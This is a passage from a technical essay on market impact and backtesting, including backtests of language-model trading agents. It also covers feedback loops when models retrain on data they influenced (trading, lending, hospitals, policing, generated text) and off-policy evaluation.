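An unrestricted fit to the Apple data gave an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% range of 0.32 to 0.66. That range rules out impact proportional to size, but the estimate is far less precise than the Tokyo result. The study covers only one stock, and the line was fitted to averages for only four size groups.

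Vasaikar also reassigned the buy and sell labels at random, and the proportion of metaorders where the price moved in the order's direction fell from 86% to about half, as expected by chance. Prices therefore move with the dominant side of trading. But the test doesn't show that the trading caused the movement, since good news can attract buyers and raise the price at the same time.

### Information or mechanics

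One of the two main explanations of impact is that orders carry information. Some buyers know something that sellers don't. Sellers can't tell which buyers these are, so they raise their prices after any purchase. The best-known model of this kind, which Kyle published in 1985, predicts that impact is proportional to the size of the order.

The other, mechanical explanation is that a large buyer uses up the cheapest offers and must then pay more to find further sellers. Suppose the number of shares on offer at each price rises in proportion to that price's distance from the current price, with slope *Γ*. The number available within a distance *d* is the area of a triangle, *Γd*²/2, so buying *Q* shares moves the price by √(2*Q*/*Γ*), which is a square-root law. Many of these sellers may be missing from the visible order book because they haven't placed their orders yet.

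Maitrier and colleagues tested the two explanations by randomly shuffling the trader identities in the Tokyo records while leaving every order and price unchanged. They then built new metaorders from the shuffled records. These artificial metaorders combined orders from unrelated traders, so they no longer matched anyone's plan. Their impact still followed the same square-root curve as that of real metaorders.

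This is strong evidence against theories in which market participants detect a particular large order and respond to it. It is weaker evidence against information-based explanations in general, because the scrambled metaorders consist of real orders that people chose to send, possibly in response to news. Random orders would be a better test. Maitrier and colleagues mention that a 2010 experiment with such orders supported the mechanical view, but its results are unpublished.

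They also found that the impact of a single market order grows with the square root of its size, provided the market has a little time to respond. This holds even for orders too small to use up the best offer, which have no immediate effect. The impact then fades roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time. If a trader sends *n* equal child orders, their fading impacts add up in proportion to √*n* times the square root of each order's size, so the combined impact grows with the square root of their total size.

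The mechanical theory also has a problem, because its standard form fits the data only if slow traders account for about one three-hundredth of the volume, and in Tokyo they accounted for about half. Maitrier and colleagues suggest that market makers, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell, pass the shares among themselves until they find a final seller. The researchers haven't yet tested this directly.

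Bonart derives the square-root law from the idea that past price changes shouldn't predict future ones, whether or not a particular trader takes part. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this requires the market to work out which anonymous orders belong together. On one reading of the theory, an isolated order placed long after the trader's previous one shouldn't follow the law. They say this prediction seems to conflict with the data they know, though they plan to check again. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports that there is no consensus on the cause.

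Bonart's theory predicts that impact will be closer to proportional when orders carry a lot of information. If the theory is right, a program with unusually good forecasts can't rely on a constant estimated from ordinary traders.

### Mistaking a footprint for a signal

Suppose the program in the worked example buys 0.56% of daily volume each time it receives its signal. The share price would have risen by 0.15% anyway, and the order adds another 0.15%, so the price history shows a rise of 0.30%. A model trained on this history will forecast a gain of 0.30%, and the most profitable order will appear to be 2.25% of daily volume. An order of that size has an average cost of 0.20%, but the price would still have risen by only 0.15% without it, so the program loses 0.05% on each trade. Retraining on those trades would make the forecast even less accurate.

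Even a worthless signal can look profitable. If the program buys 0.56% of daily volume at random times, it pays an average of 0.10% above the starting price and leaves the price 0.15% higher. Its shares show a profit of 0.05% when valued at the last price. This profit disappears when the impact fades or the program tries to sell.

The program can also learn a false pattern from its child orders. Suppose one of its inputs is the price change over the last five minutes. Its first few purchases raise the price, and its later purchases raise it further. In the data, rising prices then appear to keep rising, but this pattern lasts only while the program keeps buying.

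As with the bank's fraud scores, ordinary records don't reliably show how much of a price rise the program predicted and how much its orders caused. The program buys more when it expects a larger rise, so large orders would come before large rises even if the orders had no effect on the price.

To solve this problem, the program could decide at random whether to trade each time the signal appears, and record the price either way. The average rise after skipped signals estimates the forecast gain, and the extra rise after trades estimates the impact. In the example, each would be 0.15%.

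Price changes are noisy, so the test needs many signals. If the order takes half an hour of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, the price typically moves by about 0.55% in that time for other reasons. Detecting an impact of 0.15% in 80% of tests, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 215 trades and 215 skipped signals. Detecting the 0.02% impact of an order of 0.01% of daily volume takes about 12,000 of each.

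Skipping half of the signals gives up half of the profit. The program could instead trade either half or one and a half times its usual size, chosen at random for each signal. By the formula above, this reduces average profit by only 19%, but the difference in impact is also smaller, so the test needs almost four times as many signals. The analyst can then plot the price change against the square root of order size. The slope measures the impact, and extending the line to an order of zero gives the forecast gain.

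The program can also delay a random subset of its orders. If it starts half of them 30 minutes late, the price change during those 30 minutes shows how the price moves after the signal when the program hasn't yet bought anything. This works best for forecasts that remain useful for several hours. The price may still reflect purchases by other traders who follow a similar signal, and the program can't remove that effect by randomising its own orders.

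### Why replay flatters a trader

Replay, which traders usually call backtesting, tests a trading program on recorded data. In the simplest version, the program buys at the recorded price, and its order doesn't change the recorded prices that follow. An order for 2% of daily volume therefore appears to earn $30,000 in the last column of the profit table, when it would actually lose $7,710, and larger orders always appear to earn more.

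A better replay includes the order book and fills large purchases at the higher prices further down the list. Cheridito and Weiss (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, call this direct impact. Recorded data can be used to reproduce direct impact but not indirect impact, which arises when other traders change their behaviour in response. After a large purchase, a real seller might withdraw an offer or ask for more. In a replay, the seller's next recorded order arrives as if the purchase had never happened.

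*Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia, 2026) shows how misleading tests on recorded order books can be. The paper uses Bitcoin order books from January 2023 to test ways of selling 20 units over about 50 minutes. The median visible book contained offers to buy only 20.9 units at its ten best prices, about the size of the order. Yet selling everything at once cost 0.21 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 0.39 for selling in equal parts.

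Few traders would try this in a real market. In the replay, other traders didn't react, and each book was a five-minute average rather than the orders available at any one moment. The rules also penalised late sales, which favoured selling at once. Every learned strategy cost more than both simple ones in this test, but the result doesn't show which would be cheapest in a live market.

A learning program has more opportunity to exploit these faults than a fixed rule does. Balch and colleagues warn that such a program may learn to profit from price patterns that would disappear if the market could respond.

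### Backtests of language-model traders

Developers now let large language models make trading decisions and often test them by replay. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) compared five language-model strategies with seven simple rule-based ones on the same artificial price histories. Each strategy started with $100,000 and made 12 decisions. Xue varied only how the simulator carried out the orders. In the near-ideal setting, orders went through immediately and in full. The default stress setting delayed orders by one period, limited each to 5% of the period's volume, and added charges for price impact and for price swings within the period.

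Xue ranked the strategies by Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by its variability. These are the results for two assets in a volatile market:

| Strategy | Near-ideal execution | Default stress |
|---|---|---|
| Risk parity (a simple rule) | 11.07 (1st) | 8.69 (6th) |
| Buy and hold | 10.95 (2nd) | 9.46 (3rd) |
| GLM-5 | 9.22 (6th) | 9.59 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.02 (7th) | 9.06 (5th) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.02 (8th) | 9.22 (4th) |
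| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.19 (9th) | 9.51 (2nd) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.71 (10th) | 8.65 (7th) |

Simple rules took the top five places when execution was near ideal, but language models took four of the top five under the default stress. DeepSeek's average return rose from 5.0% to 7.6%. Xue suggests that strategies can gain when delays and failed orders prevent some of their costly trades.

Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.21 between the two settings in a volatile market and 0.82 in a calm one. The 95% ranges, 0.00 to 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.94, overlap, and in a similar comparison with ten assets the volatile-market figure rose to 0.85. The experiment therefore shows that execution rules can change a ranking when strategies have similar scores and the test is short, but it doesn't show which strategies trade better.

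Market impact explains almost none of these changes. The largest positions were about 350 shares, when around a million traded in each period, so the simulator's impact charge was well below one basis point. The limit on order size never applied and fees were the same in every setting, which leaves mainly the delay and the charge for price swings as causes. Xue's impact formula is also linear, so it gives a very small impact for small orders. If each period is a day with 2% volatility, the square-root law with *c* = 1 gives a final impact of 3.7 basis points for 350 shares. Even that would have affected only the price paid, because the artificial price history never responded to orders.

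An evaluator should separate four costs that people often group together:

- Fees are known in advance and don't affect the market.
- The spread is the gap between the best offers to buy and sell, and a market order pays about half of it.
- Delay changes the price a trader gets, for better or worse, because the market keeps moving.
- Impact is the part of the price change that the trader causes.

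Slippage, the difference between the price at the time of the decision and the price paid, usually combines half the spread, the price movement that would have happened anyway, and the order's own impact. Suppose a program decides to buy at a mid-price of $100.00 and pays an average of $100.12. Half the spread is 2 cents. When the program randomly skips such trades, the price still rises by an average of 4 cents over the same length of time. The remaining 6 cents is the estimated impact. Only the impact enters the price history as a false signal, and it grows with order size.

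Published studies of language-model traders rarely provide enough detail for such a calculation. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 papers. Of the 14 for which trading costs were relevant, seven gave partial information about them and seven gave none. The review also cites a one-year reproduction of TradingAgents, a system of several cooperating language models, in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 before costs to 0.22 after them. The published results don't show how much each cost contributed to the fall.

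Language models have an additional advantage in replay because their training data may include the later prices. Giving a model only news from before each trade doesn't remove this knowledge. Xu and colleagues found that, of the 16 papers where this mattered, 11 disclosed nothing about it and none fully ruled it out.

Testing on live data avoids that problem, since nobody knows tomorrow's prices. In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on current prices and news from the US stock market and Polymarket, where people bet on events. But they didn't model how the exchange would carry out the orders, and they assumed that the models' trades had a negligible effect on prices. That assumption is reasonable for a small purchase of Nvidia shares but riskier for a bet that few people are trading. Live data therefore don't show a trader's effect on prices unless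 the trader sends real orders.

### Reactive simulators and live trading

A reactive simulator replaces the recording with artificial traders who respond to the program's orders. Researchers can simulate the same day with and without the program and observe the difference that Bonart defines as impact. *ABIDES* (2019) describes an open-source simulator of this kind. In one experiment, researchers inserted a single purchase at 10:00 a.m. into a simulation of 30 September 2008. The purchase clearly moved the price, and larger purchases moved it further, although the other artificial traders tended to bring it back towards its historical level.

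These simulators are limited because their designers decide how everyone else reacts. Balch and colleagues filled theirs with hundreds of simple traders, each acting on an imprecise estimate of the share's true value, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how realistic such a market is. Cheridito and Weiss trained a program to sell shares in a simulator where some traders sent random orders, some responded to imbalances in the order book, and one was trying to buy or sell a large position. The program did better than standard methods there, but it may have learned to exploit weaknesses that only the artificial traders had.

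The square-root law provides a partial check on a simulator's realism. An order four times as large should move the price about twice as far, and moderate changes in execution speed should make little difference. If a simulator fails this check, its results will be misleading about order size. It could still be wrong about how real traders would respond to an unfamiliar strategy even if it passes.

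Live trading shows how the market actually reacts, but mistakes cost money and nobody can repeat the same day without the trade. The trader therefore still needs random choices to separate its impact from its forecast. Small trials are cheaper, but the trader learns little from them about large orders. A trial at 0.01% of daily volume might detect no impact, yet in the worked example the impact rises from 0.02% at that size to 0.2% at 1% of volume, which is more than the whole forecast gain. It is safer to increase orders gradually and measure the impact again at each size.

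## Retraining a model on data it has influenced

A trading program that retrains on prices its own orders have moved can become less accurate each time. Other systems reach a balance with their environment, after which retraining changes nothing. The theory of performative prediction explains when this happens and why the balance may still be a poor one.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues describe the environment's response with a distribution map, *D*. For each model *θ*, the map gives *D*(*θ*), the distribution of cases the operator will see after deploying that model. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

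PR(*θ*) = average loss of *θ* on cases from *D*(*θ*)

In repeated retraining, the operator collects data under the current model, finds the model that fits those data best, and deploys it:

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on cases from *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A stable model is already the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model.

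Suppose a trader takes a position *q* in a share and earns a return of 1 − 0.5*q* on each unit, since buying more raises the price it pays. (The square-root law fits real markets better, but linear impact keeps the algebra simple.) The trader also subtracts *q*²/2 for the risk of holding the position. Its profit is therefore

*q*(1 − 0.5*q*) − *q*²/2 = *q* − *q*²

When it retrains, the trader takes the latest return *r* as fixed and maximizes *qr* − *q*²/2, which gives *q* = *r*. Prices from before it started trading show a return of 1, so its first position is 1.

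| Round | Position | Return at that position | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.234 |
| Eventually | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.222 |

The model trained on untouched data earns nothing, the stable position of 2/3 earns 0.222, and the optimal position of 1/2 earns 0.25. The trader reaches the optimal position in round 2 but then leaves it, because a return of 0.75 seems to justify a larger position.

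At the stable position, one more unit appears to earn 2/3 and add 2/3 in risk, so the trader sees no reason to change. But buying more also lowers the return on the units it already holds, at a rate of 0.5 × 2/3, or 1/3, so it would do better by buying less. Retraining doesn't correct this because it treats the latest data as fixed, even though they depend on the trader's position.

### When retraining settles

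Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*εβ*/*γ* < 1

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that cases in one must move to match the other.
- The smoothness *β* limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the model changes by one unit.
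- The convexity *γ* is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If the curve is nearly flat, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

The proof shows that if two models differ by one unit, their retrained replacements differ by at most *εβ*/*γ*. This ratio is therefore an upper limit on the size of the loop gain. In the trader's case, *ε* is 0.5 and both *β* and *γ* are 1, so the limit is 0.5. The actual loop gain is −0.5, since each error comes back half as large and with the opposite sign. The theorem guarantees that the error falls to 1% of its original size within ten rounds, and here it takes seven.

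If the return is instead 1 − 1.2*q*, the ratio is 1.2 and the trader's positions are 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and 1.59, with each swing larger than the last. (A negative position is a bet that the price will fall.) A stable position still exists at about 0.45, but the trader can't reach it by retraining on the latest data.

Some systems with a ratio above 1 still settle, because the ratio describes the worst case. But Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions is missing, even when the model has little influence. For example, a trader might have no real signal, no risk penalty and a position limit of 1 in either direction. If the asset's return is −0.01*q*, where *q* is the trader's position, a position of 1 produces a small loss, so the trader switches to −1. That also produces a small loss, so it switches back and keeps alternating forever,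 although its effect on the price is tiny.

There may also be no stable model. If a bar fills up whenever the forecast chance of a crowd is below 50% and stays empty otherwise, a model retrained on the turnout will alternate between predicting 0% and 100%. Outcomes in real systems often jump in this way, because a bank or hospital acts when a score crosses a cut-off.

The theorem assumes the operator has unlimited data. With limited data, each model also inherits sampling errors from the models before it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives how these errors accumulate. When the model has one parameter and a constant loop gain *g*, the variance of its estimate approaches 1/(1 − *g*²) times the variance from a single round. This multiplier is 1.33 for a gain of 0.5 and 5.3 for a gain of 0.9. At a gain of 0.9, a confidence interval that accounts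 only for sampling error in the latest data would be less than half as wide as it should be.

### What finding the optimum costs

Perdomo and colleagues showed that every stable model lies within a certain distance of every optimal one, and that this distance is small when the model has little influence. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that this bound is often too loose to be useful, and they construct a case in which the only stable model is the worst possible one.

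A company promoting a new product could face the same problem. Say that promotion builds an audience, so each unit of effort brings in 0.6*q* when total effort is *q*, and that this effort costs *q*²/2. Profit is then 0.1*q*², and the company should promote as much as it can. If it starts at an effort of 1 and retrains, it observes a return of 0.6 and cuts its effort to 0.6. The return falls to 0.36, so it cuts again. Its effort keeps falling toward zero, the only stable level and the one with the lowest profit. The convergence condition holds, since *εβ*/*γ* is 0.6, below the limit of 1. Miller and colleagues showed that performative risk can behave this way once the ratio exceeds 1/2.

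An optimal model can also be worse for the people it describes. In the coin example from the first section, the coin's bias depends partly on a visible feature and partly on the model's score, with both influences set to 0.2. When the feature is favourable, the stable model predicts heads with a probability of 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. Its predictions are exaggerated, but they make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183. If heads meant that a borrower repaid, the optimal model would give the lender a lower prediction error but cause slightly more defaults among borrowers with an unfavourable feature than the stable model would.

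Performative optimality is also hard to verify. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an operator can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced, but to check whether it is optimal, the operator must know how every other model would perform on the data that other model would produce. Miller and colleagues therefore propose estimating how the environment responds to models and then choosing the best model given that response. They prove that this is efficient when the response has a simple form, such as a straight line.

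The trader could estimate its impact by varying its position at random, 0.1 above or below the stable 2/3. If the random variation in returns has a standard deviation of 0.5, then after 2,500 rounds the standard error of the estimated impact is 0.5/(0.1 × 50), or 0.1. The experiment costs an average of 0.01 in profit per round, or 25 in total. Moving to the optimum then adds about 0.028 per round, which recovers the cost after 900 rounds, so the experiment is worthwhile if the market stays the same for that long.

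Models with more parameters need more experiments. Li and colleagues estimate the response by deploying a slightly altered version of the model for each parameter, for example by charging different prices in different local markets. A pricing rule with five parameters needs five variants plus the original. This approach would be impractical for a neural network with millions of parameters.

### Retraining when rejected cases have no outcomes

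The convergence theorem assumes that the operator sees every outcome. The example by Valdrighi and colleagues, in which every applicant would repay but the lender accepts only 10% of them, shows how important this assumption is. Let *x* be 1 for the accepted 10% and −1 for the other applicants. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + *e*^(−*θx*)), where *θ* is between 0 and some maximum *B*, and the lender accepts an applicant if *θx* is at least 0.

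With every outcome known, the average loss is

0.9 ln(1 + *e*^*θ*) + 0.1 ln(1 + *e*^(−*θ*))

This rises with *θ*, so the best value is 0. But the accepted applicants contribute only the second logarithm, which falls as *θ* rises, so a lender that trains only on them chooses *B*. A lender that starts above 0 moves to *B* at its first retraining and stays there, as far as possible from the right model. If *B* is 5, the lender estimates a 0.7% chance of repayment for 90% of applicants, all of whom would repay.

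Since nobody in this population reacts to the model, the sensitivity is zero and the convergence condition holds. The example is artificial in that the model has no constant term, so it can't predict that everyone will repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data. They give each one a range for the probability of repayment and train the model to minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss within that range. They calculate the ranges from similar applicants whom the lender accepted, assuming that the probability changes by at most *L* per unit of difference between applicants. If *L* is 0.15 and accepted applicants one unit away repay 60% of the time, the range is 45% to 75%. The ranges narrow over time if successive models accept different kinds of people.

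This method may never settle on one model, but it eventually stays within *κ*/(1 − *η*) of the right stable model, where *κ* is the largest error that the ranges can cause in one round and *η* is the ratio *εβ*/*γ*. The loop therefore magnifies errors from missing outcomes just as it does other errors.

The method was tested on simulated lending based on real credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Lending decisions raised or lowered people's scores. By the end, the range for rejected applicants averaged about 16% to 24%. The model's distance from the stable model trained on every outcome was 0.212, smaller than for any other tested method without those outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds without such ranges was hardly better than training on accepted applicants alone.

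The lender has to know *L*, which it can't learn from accepted applicants. A 50% overestimate increased the distance to 0.282, but the performative risk was 0.336 either way, so the mistake did almost no harm in this simulation. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating *L*, which again required accepting a small number of applicants at random.

### Hospital models that learn from their own effects

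*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates a feedback loop using records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. The model's predictions can be self-fulfilling, like those of the hospital model in the first section. If it wrongly predicts death and the doctor trusts it, the patient receives only palliative care and dies, and the next model trains on that record.

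A simplified version shows how quickly the errors can spread. Among 900 patients who would survive with treatment, a model with a false-positive rate of 20% wrongly predicts death for 180. If doctors trust the model completely and withhold treatment from those 180, they die, and the records show only 720 survivors. The hospital retrains on these records and sets the new model's threshold so that it flags 20% of recorded survivors. If the new model also flags all patients like the 180 who died, it flags 180 + 144, or 324, of the next 900 patients who would survive with treatment. The true false-positive rate is now 36%, and it rises to 49% in the next round and 59% in the one after, while the hospital's records show 20% each time.

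Adam and colleagues found a similar rise on held-out records that the loop hadn't altered. With logistic regression, the false-positive rate kept climbing while the AUC stayed about the same. The AUC, a standard accuracy measure, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on the order of the patients, so if a model raises every patient's predicted risk and keeps the order, the AUC doesn't change, but more patients cross the threshold for palliative care. But with a random forest, a more complex model, the AUC fell below that of a model that hadn't been updated since 1997.

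A common recommendation is to retrain on the most recent year of data, because the model then adapts quickly to new conditions. This may be the best option for a hospital without a feedback loop, but in the simulation with the loop it was among the worst. Retraining on all the data, including the original records that the model hadn't influenced, slowed the rise in false positives most but didn't stop it. The rise was also slower when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement.

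Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. It uses real patient records but simulates the doctors' reactions, and few doctors would withdraw treatment because of a model's prediction alone. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more plausible, though also hypothetical, case in which a hospital turns the prediction into a rule. The hospital reserves a scarce life-support treatment for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. Its model predicts 9% for one group of transplant patients, so they no longer receive the treatment. They die, and the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients.

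A model can do harm without retraining and become more accurate as a result. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to everyone and decides to reserve it for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so they keep the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the people it helps. With invented survival rates and equal numbers of each kind of patient, the result might be:

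| Who receives radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing tumours only | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

One in ten of all patients dies because of the new policy, yet the model's AUC rises. Retraining on the new records would confirm the policy, because they show an even bigger difference between the two groups.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly ordinary conditions. They consider a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If a hospital that treated everyone stops treating patients with a poor prognosis and the AUC rises, using the model has harmed patients, whereas if a hospital that treated no one starts treating high-risk patients and the AUC falls, using it has helped them. They also showed that a model whose predicted probabilities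 are correct both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it can't have changed any outcomes. These are mathematical results, so they don't show how often hospitals harm patients in this way.

### Policing

Ensign and colleagues (2018) modelled a police force that sends patrols to districts in proportion to the crime it has recorded there. According to Adam and colleagues, a force that counts only the crimes its patrols discover eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime, even if two districts differ only slightly.

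The process may be very slow. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60% of visits to one district and 50% of visits to the other, and each district starts with 100 recorded crimes. Ignoring chance variation, the first district's record grows in proportion to the second's raised to the power 1.2. When the second has 1,000 recorded crimes, the first has about 1,585 and receives 61% of patrols. The first district's share reaches 80% only after the two districts have about half a million recorded crimes between them. If the force instead weighted each discovered crime by the inverse of the chance that a patrol would visit that district, the first district's share would settle at 6/11, or about 55%, matching its share of crime.

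The best-known field evidence comes from Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), who used a randomized trial in Los Angeles to compare patrols guided by an algorithm with patrols guided by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested. The trial is stronger evidence about what happened in Los Angeles than a model would be, but it doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because analysts also study past crime and both methods could have the same loop. The trial also didn't test whether patrols become more concentrated over years of retraining. Any such loop should be weaker for crimes like burglary, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

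### Text models trained on generated text

People publish model-generated text and image labels, and developers collect some of this material to train later models. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that labels photos of hospital workers. Two-thirds of the workers are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nobody could tell which from the photos. The classifier with the fewest errors labels everyone a nurse. If the next dataset contains equal numbers of old photos and newly labelled ones, 83% of its labels will be "nurse". A classifier that labels a random two-thirds as nurses makes more mistakes but keeps the proportion at 67%.

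They proved a limit on how much bias can build up. Between versions, people add *m* new examples and the model adds *k*. If each model's output differs in bias from its training data by at most *δ*, and this gap doesn't grow with more data, the total added bias never exceeds

*δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*

This is the formula for total error in a loop whose gain is the model's share of new data, *k*/(*m* + *k*). The limit is 2*δ* if the model produces half of the new examples and 10*δ* if it produces 90%.

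Taori and Hashimoto also ran experiments with real models and simulated feedback. An image classifier stayed stable, but a system that labelled people's roles in photos quickly became more gender-biased, and a language model's text became more toxic and repetitive. The language model was much more stable when its text was drawn at random from its probabilities than when it was generated by beam search, which looked for the most probable wording.

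Much depends on whether new data replace the old data or join them. Suppose each model estimates an average from its training data and then generates *n* new values around that estimate, with variance *σ*². If each model trains only on the previous model's output, every generation adds an independent error with variance *σ*²/*n*, and after 100 generations the total is 100*σ*²/*n*. If developers keep everything, the newest batch is only a small part of the data, and the total variance is

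(*σ*²/*n*)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65*σ*²/*n*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar limit for linear regression. They also trained small language models in both ways and found that performance on real text got worse with replacement but not with accumulation. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), who had reported severe deterioration, mostly studied replacement.

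But keeping old data is less effective against systematic errors. Suppose every model's output is higher than its training data by the same amount *b*. After 100 generations the error is 100*b* with replacement and about 5.2*b* with accumulation, and both keep growing. If people supply half of each new batch, the error stays below 2*b* permanently, by Taori and Hashimoto's limit. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of human examples as well as an archive of old ones. The experiments used controlled mixtures of data, so they don't measure how much damage generated text has done to commercial models.

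### Choosing a remedy

The trader's example allows a direct comparison of the main remedies. The figures are the profit per round in the long run.

| Training method | Return of 1 − 0.5*q* | Return of 1 − 1.2*q* |
|---|---|---|
| Use only data from periods without trades | 0 | −0.70 |
| Retrain on the latest data | 0.222 | grows unstable |
| Retrain on the latest data, less often | 0.222, reached later | grows unstable, but later |
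| Retrain on all data so far | 0.222 | 0.103 |
| Estimate the response, then optimize | 0.25 | 0.147 |

**Keeping older data** makes the strongly reactive market stable because each new return has less influence on the average. The trader's positions become 1, 0.4, 0.44 and 0.448, approaching the stable value of 0.45. But old data slow the model's response to outside changes. They also contain no outcomes for people the operator has always rejected, which is why reusing them helped so little in the lending simulation.

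**Retraining less often** leaves the loop gain per round unchanged, so an unstable loop remains unstable. But it gives outcomes more time to arrive and the operator more time to notice a problem. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, a model that was never updated did better than one retrained in the loop but much worse than one retrained on clean data. It is therefore reasonable to leave a model alone temporarily when the operator suspects a strong loop.

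**An untreated holdout group** is a set of randomly chosen cases that the operator handles without the model. Data from this group alone are useless to the trader, which needs to know the return when it does trade, but useful to a hospital that predicts readmissions, which needs to know each patient's risk without extra care. If extra care lowers readmissions among high-risk patients from 20% to 15%, withholding it from 500 of them causes about 25 more readmissions. But the hospital can then estimate the untreated rate with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and train the next model on outcomes that the current model's predictions haven't changed.

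In the radiotherapy example, a holdout group in which everyone still received treatment would have revealed the harm, because 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive in that group, compared with 20% elsewhere. Adam and colleagues doubt that clinics would accept random decisions, since doctors may lose trust in a model that treats similar patients differently. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomizing whole hospitals or teams instead, but warn that these trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end.

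A hospital that can't randomize may still have cases in which doctors decided without seeing a prediction, or treated the patient despite a poor one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests using these cases and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data, and the cases may be unusual, since doctors who ignore a poor prognosis often have a reason to.

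**Modelling the response** gives the best result in the table, but only if the model of the response is right. In medicine, this means predicting a patient's outcome separately for each possible treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues say such models should ideally learn from randomized trials, because ordinary records may omit why doctors chose a treatment.

A small pilot can measure how people respond to a model before a full launch, but people outside the pilot may respond differently. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a German employment agency that tests a model in Bavaria and offers job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. In the worst case, people in the pilot behave as the model predicts while the rest of the country does the opposite. The paper's guarantees weaken as the model changes more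 people's outcomes, so an agency that assigns more people to training learns less reliably about the population. The paper illustrates this with German employment records. Because the guarantees describe worst cases, the actual errors could be much smaller.

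## Judging a new version before and after release

Before replacing a model, an operator usually scores the old and new versions on recent cases to see which is better, but the old version helped produce those cases. If a navigation service has always sent drivers along the main road, its records show a fast, nearly empty side road. A new version that recommends the side road will score well on those records, even if the road would become congested once drivers followed its advice.

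### Estimating results from old logs

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Off-policy evaluation uses logs from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. For single decisions, it can use inverse-propensity weighting, as Stripe did with released payments. This method weights each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action, divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

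Suppose a company's support system sends 80% of questions to a chatbot and 20% to human staff, choosing at random. A new version would send every question to staff. Of 1,000 logged questions, staff received 200 and solved 150. Each of the 200 has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the chatbot's questions have a weight of 0. The new version's estimated success rate is 150 × 5/1,000, or 75%.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combined such weights with a model that predicts outcomes. Their estimate is the average over all logged cases of

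predicted outcome of the new policy's action + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome of the logged action)

If the model predicts that staff solve 70% of questions, the second part adds 200 × 5 × 0.05/1,000, or 5 points, and the estimate is again 75%. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the weights or the model is correct. Correct weights make the second part cancel the model's error, and if the model is correct, the differences average zero, so wrong weights do no harm. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, which leaves a smaller error than either. An analyst who wrongly believes that staff received 25% of questions will use a weight of 4 instead of 5 and get 74%, whereas weighting alone would give 60%.

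The outcome model can also reduce chance variation. Suppose staff solve 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and half of all questions are easy. A model that predicts these rates lowers the standard error from 5.6 percentage points to 2.8. But averaging the results of the 200 questions that went to staff gives a standard error of 3.1, so the model adds little here. It helps more when it predicts outcomes well and the weights vary a lot. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) reports lower variance than earlier methods across extensive experiments.

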